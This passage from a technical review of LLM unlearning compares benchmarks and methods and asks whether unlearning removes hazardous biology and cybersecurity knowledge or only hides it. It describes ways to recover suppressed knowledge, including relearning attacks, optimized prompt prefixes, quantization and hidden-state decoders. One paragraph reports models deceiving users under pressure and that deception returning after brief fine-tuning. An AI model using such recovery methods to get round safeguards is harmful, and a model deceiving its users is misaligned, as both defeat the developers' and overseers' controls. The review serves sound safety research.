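Some researchers merge forgetting and retention into one number, which can be misleading. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, take the harmonic mean of three quantities: model utility, one minus the probability the model gives to the forgotten answers, and one minus the overlap in wording between its answers and the forgotten ones. For a reference model that never saw 1% of the authors, these are 0.597, 0.834 and 0.586, so its score is

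3 / (1/0.597 + 1/0.834 + 1/0.586) ≈ 0.655

The paper's own unlearning method scored at least 0.800, higher than the reference model, which had never learned the facts. The reference model loses points because even an answer produced without knowledge of the facts shares some words with the true one. If the goal is to match a model retrained without the facts, scoring above the reference model is not an improvement.

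MUSE uses real text. The model should forget the Harry Potter books in one version and 889 BBC news articles in the other. Researchers judge the result by six criteria.

| Criterion | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | Can the model continue a forgotten passage word for word? |
| Knowledge memorization | Can it answer questions about the forgotten text? |
| Privacy leakage | Can someone tell that the text was in its training data? |
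| Utility | Can it still answer questions about the text it should keep? |
| Scalability | Do the results hold when there is more text to forget? |
| Sustainability | Do they hold after several requests in a row? |

*MUSE* (2024) scores memorization and utility by how much the model's wording overlaps with the correct text. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts, with instructions that each answer be a short phrase copied exactly and that common knowledge not be enough to find it. A good utility score therefore shows that a model still remembers details, but not that it can use them in new circumstances.

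The last two criteria matter for dangerous knowledge because developers may discover new hazards after releasing a model. On the news articles, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that their method stayed stable with four times as much text and after four successive requests, while the strongest rival method collapsed in both tests.

Because TOFU and MUSE test isolated facts and particular texts, they say little about dual-use science.

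### What the scores get wrong

Even TOFU's invented authors are less independent than they seem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into a multiple-choice test and used some of the questions to fine-tune a model that predates the benchmark. The model's accuracy rose significantly on the remaining questions, which were about different people. It had probably learned regularities in how the profiles or the wrong options were written. Successfully unlearning some authors could therefore lower the score on the others, even though no real knowledge links them.

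Test scores also depend on the answer format. Feng and colleagues placed an optimized string of text before WMDP's biology questions to draw out knowledge that an unlearned model was supposed to have lost. The model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Their work concerns tests of forgetting, but the same problem applies to tests of retained ability, because choosing the right letters on MMLU does not show that a model can still write a sound treatment plan.

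Scores based on wording can miss knowledge that the model still has. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a measure of overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained the key word, "English".

### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Earlier experiments had tested only indirectly whether entanglement makes unlearning more harmful, by varying the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt varied the model and kept the data and unlearning method fixed.

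The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7% of the text, were the forget domain. Medicine, chemistry and the environment counted as adjacent subjects, and everything else was the retain domain. To control entanglement, the researchers used Shilov and colleagues' gradient masking, which steers what a model learns about biology into a small set of reserved weights. They trained one model without masking and applied it to the other five for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it. They left the reserved weights in place afterwards because they wanted models that differed in how hard biology was to unlearn.

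They checked that this worked by recording each model's internal activity on articles from different domains and measuring the distances between the resulting vectors. By three measures, the vectors for biology moved farther from those for other subjects as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60% masking.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent is a version of gradient difference that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The table compares the least entangled models with the most entangled one after enough unlearning to raise the loss on biology by 0.4.

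| Method | Harm to the retain domain | Harm to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | Lower, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

Performance fell more in adjacent subjects than in the retain domain, partly because those subjects are closer to biology and partly because none of the methods trained on them.

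This is good evidence that a model's internal organization affects how much useful ability it loses in unlearning, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. It does not completely isolate the effect of entanglement because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, masking may have changed other properties of the models. For example, masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which could itself make that knowledge easier to remove. With only six models, in two clusters, it is also hard to say how the loss changes between the extremes.

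The forgetting was mild, since a rise of 0.4 in loss means that the typical probability of a correct token fell by about a third. In Ataee and Triantafillou's test of RMU, the 10,000-fold rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise in loss of about 9.2. This difference in forgetting may explain why RMU did so little harm to adjacent subjects in one experiment and so much in the other.

The experiment shows that developers can reduce part of the loss of useful ability by training the model differently, but it did not measure the loss on tasks that require the deleted information.

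### Cutting along the boundary

Other researchers try to protect harmless knowledge during unlearning. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti starts from pairs of similar requests, one harmless and one hazardous. For example, the harmless request might be about checking that a patch fixes a software flaw, and the hazardous one about exploiting the flaw.

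The method records a layer's internal activity on the harmless requests and finds a small set of directions that captures 95% of it. It then stops unlearning from changing how the layer responds along those directions. If W is the layer's original weights, ΔW the change that unlearning would make and V a matrix whose columns are the protected directions, the new weights are

W′ = W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

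If an activity h lies entirely within the protected directions, (I − VVᵀ)h = 0, so W′h = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the protected directions took up 8% of the available dimensions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

Qwen3.5-4B went from complying with 22.5% of the hazardous requests to 3.9%, and still complied with every harmless one. But complying here only means attempting an answer, whether or not it was correct, and the multiple-choice scores are less impressive.

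| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Hazardous knowledge hardly changed in the first three models. Granite lost 77% of its advantage over guessing on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, but it also lost 73% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing hazardous requests and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3 almost never refused anything before unlearning, and the method did not change that.

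A related method from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which also confines unlearning to directions that should not affect retained knowledge, did better. The paper reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on two models. The reason for the difference is unclear, because Ronchetti did not compare his method with RMU and the two studies mostly used different models.

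The mathematical guarantee covers only activity within the directions that the sample of harmless requests revealed. This matters for robustness because, when a doctor describes a disease that nobody has seen before, the model's activity may lie partly outside those directions, where unlearning can change its response. A larger sample would protect more cases but leave fewer dimensions for unlearning to change. In the middle and later layers that Ronchetti examined, raising the sample from 10 requests to 500 increased the protected share from 4% of the dimensions to about 27%. To capture 99% of the activity instead of 95%, he had to protect 59% of the dimensions.

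### Well-connected facts

Entanglement may also affect which of the target facts survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied two subjects, the Harry Potter books and US senators. For each, they drew a graph that links people, places and other items mentioned together. They then scored every question by the items it names:

score = sum of (times named × 0.85^distance)

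An item's distance is the number of links between it and the subject's nearest central figure. A central figure named once adds 1, and an item two links away adds about 0.72.

Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains a model to give generic continuations in place of the target facts, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs reversed it, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so the best-connected facts were slightly more likely to be lost.

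Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to name more items without changing their meaning. This raised the proportion of correct answers from 0.11 to 0.69 with the first method, but lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 with gradient ascent. They suggest that gradient ascent damages the same weights repeatedly because connected facts share them.

If that explanation is right, gradient ascent could be especially harmful to a model's knowledge of the basic biology that many hazardous facts share. But the study measured connections between words in a text, which may differ from connections in a neural network. Naming more items also gives a model more clues, which could explain the first method's result without assuming anything about the model's weights. The correlations after gradient ascent are weak too, accounting for at most about 6% of the variation in recall.

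### What an average can miss

None of these scores for retained ability measures regret under a distribution shift. MMLU uses exam questions, TOFU and MUSE test recall, and Wybitul and colleagues measured loss on ordinary Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered models didn't measure regret under a shift either.

A loss that appears only in rare conditions can easily go undetected in such scores. Suppose one MMLU question in 200, about 70 in all, depended on the deleted knowledge, and accuracy on those questions fell by 10 points. The overall score would fall by 0.05 points, which is much less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points for a score near 58%.

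Testing adjacent subjects helps because unlearning does the most damage there, but those tests use familiar questions too. A large fall in virology scores also doesn't prove that a model will do badly in an outbreak, because the doctors may not need the facts it lost.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) may contain the closest existing test. It adds words from the forget domain to questions that a model should still be able to answer, and unlearned models can fail when these words appear. This change in conditions is plausible, since a question about hospital staffing may happen to mention a dangerous virus. But the test mainly measures whether a word triggers the effects of unlearning, not whether the model has lost a fact it needs to decide well.

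### A test that would decide it

A decisive experiment would measure regret before and after removal, in conditions where the removed fact changes the best decision. It could borrow TOFU's idea of invented facts, so that no model could know them from elsewhere and researchers could calculate the best policy exactly. The chemical plant would do, with an invented contaminant:

1. Train an original model on documents about the plant, including some that say how contamination affects stability.
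2. Train a reference model on the same documents without that information.
3. Apply unlearning to a copy of the original model.
4. Describe many interventions to all three models and ask each one what to do. In some cases, such as a leak, the deleted fact should matter. In others, such as a repair that makes every batch stable, it should not.

Researchers should first confirm that the original model has low regret throughout. They should report both the worst and average regret, and have the models write out their decisions as well as choose lettered answers. They could then repeat the test with the missing fact in the prompt to see whether the models can still use it.

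The reference model makes it possible to split the cost of unlearning in two. Writing R for regret:

R(unlearned) − R(original) = [R(reference) − R(original)] + [R(unlearned) − R(reference)]

The first bracket is the regret caused by missing information, which is the part the theorems address. The second is the extra regret caused by the unlearning method, which better engineering might reduce. Suppose that after a leak the original model has a regret of 0.02, the reference model 0.16 and the unlearned model 0.25. Unlearning has then added 0.23 to the regret, 0.14 from missing information and 0.09 from damage to other knowledge.

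For real hazards, a model trained on filtered data could serve as the reference, and experts could write the outbreak cases. The best policy would be harder to calculate, so researchers might have to compare the models with a panel of doctors instead.

A low regret would need careful interpretation. If the reference model did well after a leak, either the task did not require the deleted fact or the model had inferred it from the remaining documents. If the reference model did badly and the unlearned model did well, the unlearned model had most likely never lost the fact.

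## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

If an unlearned model still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, its good scores on everything else don't show what it could do without that knowledge. Researchers usually check for remaining knowledge with a relearning test, in which they briefly train the unlearned model on related text and see how quickly the missing knowledge returns. But any model learns something from training, so a good test has to distinguish knowledge that was already in the weights from knowledge the model gained during the test.

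### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger dealt with this problem in 2024 by choosing facts that are no help in guessing one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. Their test has four steps:

1. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Apply unlearning to both groups.
3. Train the unlearned model on T alone.
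4. Test it on V.

If unlearning has erased the facts in V, training on T cannot bring them back, because T contains no information about them. But if unlearning has only taught the model to avoid answers of this kind, training on T should weaken that avoidance for V too.

They ran the test on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, using four sets of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, WMDP questions, and invented birth years. To make the WMDP questions independent, they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, which left 785 of 3,260. In each set, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and kept each method weak enough that accuracy on the retained subjects fell by no more than 5%. The measure of success was

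recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model / accuracy on V of the original model

with both models tested after training on T. For all three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The ratio is slightly flattering to the attack because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived.

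Deeb and Roger could still recover the dates of events after making RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25%, no better than guessing. This suggests that the need to protect the model's other abilities does not explain the methods' failure.

The results differed for the invented birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, 35% is close to the 31% that a model could reach without having learned them, so these two methods may have removed the facts rather than hidden them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors by fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well unlearning removes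 knowledge from pretraining. For the same reason, a test of regret with an invented contaminant should include the facts about it in the pretraining data.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a low one doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on T could leave V hidden. The design also requires facts that researchers can separate into independent sets, and nobody can divide the ability to write code that way.

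### One hazardous subject brings back another

RMU-type methods still fail this test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP's cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and training on the other facts raised it to 54.6%.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on a little loosely related text could "jog" an unlearned model's memory. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, have since shown that the text can even be about a different subject. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, using a variant of RMU that adds a fixed random direction to the model's internal activity on hazardous text. They then trained copies of the unlearned model on a handful of documents from one subject and tested them on both.

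| | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| After training on biology | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| After training on cybersecurity | 58.1% | 42.3% |

Training on cybersecurity text restored the model's biology knowledge almost as well as training on biology text did. Cybersecurity text does not teach virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. It probably returned because unlearning had disturbed the model's activity on both subjects in the same way. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore it, so disturbing the weights with further training was not enough. This may depend on the unlearning method, since O'Brien and colleagues found that Wikipedia text did weaken circuit breaking, which resembles RMU.

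Dang and colleagues also made a version that pushes hazardous text towards a direction associated with truthfulness. After retraining on a handful of biology documents, this model still scored only 25.3% on hazardous biology, which suggests that the knowledge had been removed. But it scored 62.8% when the researchers compared it with the original model and cancelled the shift that unlearning had caused. This method would be useless to an attacker, because someone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one. It is a better measurement than retraining, though, because the model doesn't learn from any text. Dang and colleagues concede that their methods may be "superficial masking".

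### Compression can undo unlearning

Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights, a process called quantization. In a 4-bit format, each weight in a block must take one of 16 values. Rounding adds no information about biology, so if a model regains unlearned biology knowledge after quantization, that knowledge was still in its weights before rounding.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain why some unlearned knowledge returns when a model's weights are rounded to a limited set of values. Gradient methods spread their changes over billions of weights, so each weight changes very little. For Llama-3.1-8B, they estimate that gradient ascent can change a typical weight by only about 0.000002 before it harms the retained abilities too much. The narrowest gap between two permitted values is about 0.00084, roughly 380 times as large. Most weights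 therefore round to the same value as they would have without unlearning. Perhaps one in several hundred is close enough to a rounding boundary to round differently.

If every weight rounded to its old value, the compressed unlearned model would be identical to the compressed original. In practice the recovery was partial, and models unlearned by gradient methods regained several percentage points on hazardous biology. Earlier work that Sadhu and colleagues cite found recoveries of up to 83%.

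Some methods appeared to survive compression, but they had caused little forgetting for rounding to undo. In 94 experiments with other people's methods, those that kept the model close to the original lowered accuracy on the forget domain by an average of 1.6 points. When Sadhu and colleagues strengthened these methods, the models did forget, but their MMLU scores fell to between 20% and 30%, near the level of guessing.

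### Answers in the hidden states

Researchers can also look for the knowledge without changing the model. At its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector of internal activity by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model represents the founding date of the World Health Organization by moving its final vector one step in some direction for 1948 and one step in the opposite direction for 1949. If this movement changes every score by the same amount, anyone who can read the vector can tell with certainty which date it represents, even though the output contains no information about the date.

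In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. The output reveals knowledge only to the extent that the model's last step is sensitive to the relevant direction in the hidden activity, but the earlier layers determine how much knowledge that activity contains. Training can therefore stop the output from revealing any of the knowledge while the hidden activity still contains as much of it as before.

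To find out whether real unlearned models are like this, they trained a small decoder at each layer to produce answers from the hidden activity. They used 80% of the forget questions for training and the other 20% for testing. The decoders recovered substantial knowledge from models unlearned on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. For example, one question in MUSE's news set is about the year a television presenter hosted a particular stag party. The unlearned model answered 2004, but a decoder three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005.

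RMU scored well as an unlearning method on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, but the decoders recovered more knowledge from it than its score suggested. Earlier, simpler probes, which only had to choose between lettered options, had found little in RMU models. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

A decoder's success also needs careful interpretation, because training it on four fifths of the answers may help it guess the rest. Feng and colleagues found that TOFU's questions share regularities that could help with such guessing. The ideal control would be to use the same decoder on a model that never saw the text. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for an exact year or for long passages of a news article, which the decoders also partly recovered.

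### Copying a model that never knew

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately made a model give the same answers as one that had never seen the unwanted data. They wanted to see whether the knowledge would be gone when unlearning was perfect by every test of outputs.

The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the language to forget. They trained a second model, the oracle, only on the English. They then used distillation, which trains a "student" network to give every possible next token the same probability as a "teacher" network does. The oracle was the teacher for two students, one that started with the bilingual model's weights and one that started with random weights. Both students learned to copy the oracle almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as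 English. Finally, the researchers trained the oracle and both students on Korean.

| Model | Starting weights | Training | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | English text | Slow |
| Fresh student | Random | Copying the oracle | Slow |
| Converted student | Bilingual model | Copying the oracle | Fast |

The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. It also held when Lee and colleagues tried several training rates and used the fastest relearning for each model.

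Before relearning, no test of outputs could have distinguished the converted student from the oracle. Most unlearning methods adjust a model's outputs, and this experiment used an ideal target that real developers do not have. The fresh student learned from the same outputs and relearned slowly, so the difference came from the weights the converted student had inherited rather than from the target.

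This suggests that a developer could apply ordinary unlearning to a model and then distill it into a fresh network, which copies the model's behavior without inheriting its weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, these student networks relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The method works better when the teacher has lost the unwanted skill and kept the rest. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to still solve and 6.8% on those it wasn't. A method that trains for maximum uncertainty produced a teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and its student was harder to retrain.

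Training a fresh network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They called this UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to destroy and β sets the size of the noise. When α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage made relearning slower but repair more costly. At its strongest, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on filtered data at 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

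Spending 60% of the cost of training is still a huge expense for a large model. But developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the teacher first would add little to the cost of distillation.

UNDO's results were weaker on actual hazardous knowledge. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it slowed relearning on WMDP but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved roughly the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation to repair the model, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

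In a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee goes further and doubts that any method can remove knowledge robustly without a lot of compute. Lee argues that networks do not store abilities separately, so removing one means rebuilding the structure that supports it, and the compute required grows with the amount of structure. The experiments are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because they show only that one idealized kind of training fails in small models. A method that acts on the weights or the internal activity might still do better.

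### Why a model might relearn quickly

Fast relearning can have three causes, which matter in different ways.

- **Hidden facts.** The weights still contain the particular facts, and training makes the model use them again.
- **Reusable structure.** The facts are gone, but the weights contain something that makes them easy to learn, such as the vocabulary and basic concepts of virology.
- **Easy new learning.** The text used in the test is enough to teach the subject to any capable model, including one that never knew it.

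Hidden facts help an attacker most, because the model might supply knowledge that the attacker's own documents lack. If the model has only kept reusable structure or can only learn new material easily, the attacker has to find the dangerous text first. Structure may also be worth keeping. A hospital's model that had lost hazardous facts but kept the concepts of virology could interpret documents that doctors gave it during an outbreak.

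The speed at which a model relearns something doesn't by itself show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or hid it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a 2026 paper on erasing memorized text, reports that a secret edited out of a small model came back after a single step of training on the secret itself. But the unedited model needed two steps to become equally confident, so in such a small test the fast return is almost no evidence that the secret was still there. Better evidence is that a probe could still identify the secret perfectly in the edited model's internal activity.

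In larger tests too, retraining can teach a model text it did not know before. Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained unlearned models on some of the MUSE news articles they had been made to forget, then measured how closely the models could continue the articles. The original model scored 56.3, but one retrained model scored 78.9. Hidden knowledge alone cannot explain a score above the original model's, so retraining must have taught the model some of the text.

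The control for this is to give the same training to a model that never knew the subject. Lee and colleagues' oracle is such a model, and it learned Korean slowly, so the converted student's speed cannot be explained by Korean being easy to learn from scratch. But knowledge of Korean is mostly grammar and vocabulary, and it is hard to say what a single hidden fact would be in either. The experiment therefore shows that something useful survived in the student, but not whether it was facts or structure.

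Deeb and Roger's design separates retained facts from retained structure. General knowledge of 1970s history isn't enough to infer that a particular event happened in 1975 rather than 1973, so if a model recovers the exact year after training on the years of other events, that year was still in its weights. To detect retained structure, researchers could train two models on invented facts about the subject: the unlearned model and one never trained on that subject. Neither model can have seen these facts before, so if the unlearned model learns them faster, it has kept something that helps.

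| Cause | Independent facts return without being in the training text | Invented facts are easier to learn than for a model new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Reusable structure | No | Yes |
| Easy new learning | No | No |

The causes can occur together, so a thorough study would run both tests on the same model. In Deeb and Roger's study of facts from pretraining, hidden facts are clearly a large part of the explanation. The evidence is much less clear for broad abilities such as finding flaws in software, because the test with independent facts doesn't apply to them.

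Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two 32-billion-parameter models not to make false statements under pressure, such as an instruction to agree with the user. This lowered the rate of deception from more than 50% to under 3%, but brief training on deceptive answers restored most of the deception. In a control similar to the one above, the same training was far less effective at producing deception on questions where the original model had been honest. Much of the restored deception must therefore have been dormant rather than newly learned.

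### Defenses and where they fail

Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an early defense that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. The defense failed when they searched more widely for effective training settings. Newer defenses do better, but each has been tested against a limited set of attacks.

Xiao and colleagues start from the observation that a model's internal activity on the forget text varies mostly along a few directions. Unlearning mainly changes the activity along these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction:

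share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·t)

Here σ² is the variance of the activity along the direction, t is the amount of relearning and c is a constant. By this formula, relearning that reverses 95% of the change along one direction reverses only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore concentrates on low-variance directions. The table shows its effect on a method that alters the output of some of the network's internal units. "Gradient cleaning" is an earlier technique that removes the high-variance directions from each training step.

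| Method | MMLU | Hazardous cybersecurity after unlearning | After training on the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | |
| Altered outputs only | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With minor components | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With gradient cleaning | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The combination gave the most promising of these results, since the model regained only about a fifth of its original advantage over guessing and lost almost nothing on MMLU. Some of that fifth may not be hidden knowledge, because WMDP's answer options contain clues. But the new idea contributed little by itself, lowering the recovered score by less than one point when added to RMU alone. The formula also assumes that the attacker trains on text with the same pattern of variation as the forget text, and someone who knew about the defense might train differently.

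To make unlearning withstand compression, which rounds weights to a limited set of permitted values, Sadhu and colleagues identify the parts of a network that contribute most to hazardous answers, then restrict unlearning to about 3% of the weights. They enlarge any change smaller than the narrowest gap between permitted values. Compression lowered the unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology by another 4 points instead of raising it, and its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original. Their claim that every enlarged change must survive rounding seems too strong, because the permitted values are unevenly spaced and a weight in a wider gap may still round to the same value as before. Surviving compression is also less of an achievement than surviving retraining, because rounding does not target the missing knowledge.

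They propose a measure of whether the old mechanism is gone:

divergence = sum of |old contribution − new contribution| / sum of |old contribution|

The sums run over the connections that originally produced the answers. A value near 0 means the mechanism is intact, and a value near 1 means it has largely changed. Their method scored 1.14, but restricting unlearning to a random set of weights of the same size still scored 0.74. A method can therefore score high without finding the right mechanism, and a high score doesn't rule out that the model can produce the same answers another way.

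Reisizadeh and colleagues train a model against decoders meant to recover the forgotten text from its hidden states at several layers. On MUSE's news articles, this method resisted relearning best of the six they compared, but relearning still restored a good deal of what the model had forgotten.

| | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Best rival after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
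| Continuing articles word for word | 56.3 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 39.5 |
| Answering questions about them | 63.7 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 49.5 |

The model also revealed much of the knowledge without retraining. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, its leakage score was 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original model.

Another approach is to simulate relearning during training and teach the model to withstand it. In Tang and Khanna's experiments on deception, this protected the model against the simulated attack. But it took ten times as much computation per step, and the resulting model relied less on legitimate context, such as instructions from the company running it. This matters for robustness because a model in unfamiliar conditions depends on what people tell it about those conditions.

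Apparent resistance to retraining can also be misleading. Among the unlearned models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, RMU's regained 27 percentage points on hazardous questions and Adaptive RMU's regained 30. Some others regained very little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. A report of resistance is therefore hard to interpret unless it also shows that the model can still learn and answer ordinary questions. Good scores on forgetting don't guarantee resistance either. The method by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues outscored even TOFU's reference model, but its forgetting also weakened when they trained the model on the forgotten text.

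### What hidden knowledge means for the theorems

Richens and Everitt's theorems concern knowledge that an observer can recover from an agent's behavior. Relearning tests, compression and probes can reveal knowledge that its behavior does not show. For example, the oracle and the converted student behave almost identically, so an observer using the theorems' method would learn practically the same things from both, even though one has kept much more Korean than the other.

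Fast relearning shows that current methods often fail to remove knowledge. It doesn't show how much robustness, if any, would be lost if they succeeded, because the theorems set only a minimum on the information in a robust agent's weights, and the weights may contain more.

Hiding knowledge does not avoid the theoretical limit, however. Suppose a developer hides the effect of contamination at the chemical plant so thoroughly that the fact never influences the operator model's output. When a leak contaminates every batch, the model's regret is 0.5, the same as if the fact had been removed. The plant would lose its robust operator, and a saboteur could still retrieve the fact by retraining the model.

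Suppression can be incomplete. A model might answer "I don't know" when asked what the contaminant does, but still shut the plant down after a leak. Its robustness would then come from the knowledge it appeared to have lost, and an observer could infer the 0.8 from its decisions.

To distinguish these cases, researchers could combine a relearning test with the test of regret. They could invent a hundred contaminants with randomly chosen effects, describe them all in the pretraining data, and then apply unlearning to all of them. They would measure the model's regret in simulated leaks, then retrain a copy on the effects of half the contaminants and test that copy on the other half.

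| | Effects of the other half return | Effects of the other half stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret after a leak | The model probably still used the facts | The model may have managed without the facts |
| High regret after a leak | The model had the facts but did not use them | The result fits the theoretical limit |

If a model had low regret and the facts did not return in relearning tests, that would be the strongest evidence that removal can preserve robustness. Because relearning tests can miss hidden facts, the result would need to be checked against a reference model trained without the descriptions. That model contains no hidden facts, so it should also have low regret if robustness doesn't depend on them.

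## Whether a model can rebuild what was removed

If a developer filters the training data to remove every document that states a dangerous fact, the model never learns that fact, so no relearning test will find it hidden in the weights. But the model may still be able to work it out from what it did learn.

Critics of *Deep Ignorance* argued in 2025 that a filtered model might fail when someone asks about a hazard by name, but that a user could describe the desired effect instead and let the model derive the rest from ordinary science. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the science or weaken the reasoning that also makes the model useful for other tasks. One critic suspected that any model so easily kept ignorant was just not very intelligent. The critics conceded, though, that language models had so far been poor at innovation and might therefore never manage such reconstructions.

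Whether a model can rebuild a removed fact affects both robustness and safety. A model that can rebuild the fact can use it to decide well in unfamiliar conditions, so the removal does not reduce robustness but gives little protection. If the model cannot rebuild it, the removal works, but the model's regret rises wherever the fact changes the best decision.

At the chemical plant, suppose the developer deletes only the fact that contaminated batches are unstable 80% of the time. The model still knows that 5% of batches are contaminated, that 10% of clean batches are unstable, and that 13.5% of all batches are. Writing x for the missing number:

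0.05x + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135, so x = 0.8

By Deeb and Roger's standard, the developer has removed nothing, since the weights still contain full information about the 80% figure. Deleting the 13.5% figure as well would remove that information, because x could then be anything from 0 to 1. This second deletion would do no harm on ordinary days, because the model could still infer that between 9.5% and 14.5% of batches are unstable, well below the 30% at which it should shut down. After a leak, however, it could not work out whether to shut down.

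### Everything that follows from a set of facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, count a fact as deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model retains. Their definition uses the deductive closure, which is everything that follows from a set of facts by given rules. If K is what the model knew, U what unlearning removed, R the rules and Ω the closure, the condition for a target fact k is

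k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila is Wyatt's mother. The model also knows that Camila is married to Xavier, that Xavier is the father of Wyatt and Nora, that Camila is Nora's mother, and that Wyatt and Nora are siblings. The rules are that a parent's spouse is also a parent, that siblings have the same parents, and that children of the same father are siblings.

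The model can reach the target by two routes. Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, so Camila must be Wyatt's mother. Or Wyatt is the brother of Nora, whose mother is Camila. The developer has to break both routes, which allows four combinations:

| Links deleted along with the target | Can the model still deduce the target? |
|---|---|
| The marriage, and Camila as Nora's mother | No |
| The marriage, and the siblings | Yes: the children share a father, so they are siblings and share a mother |
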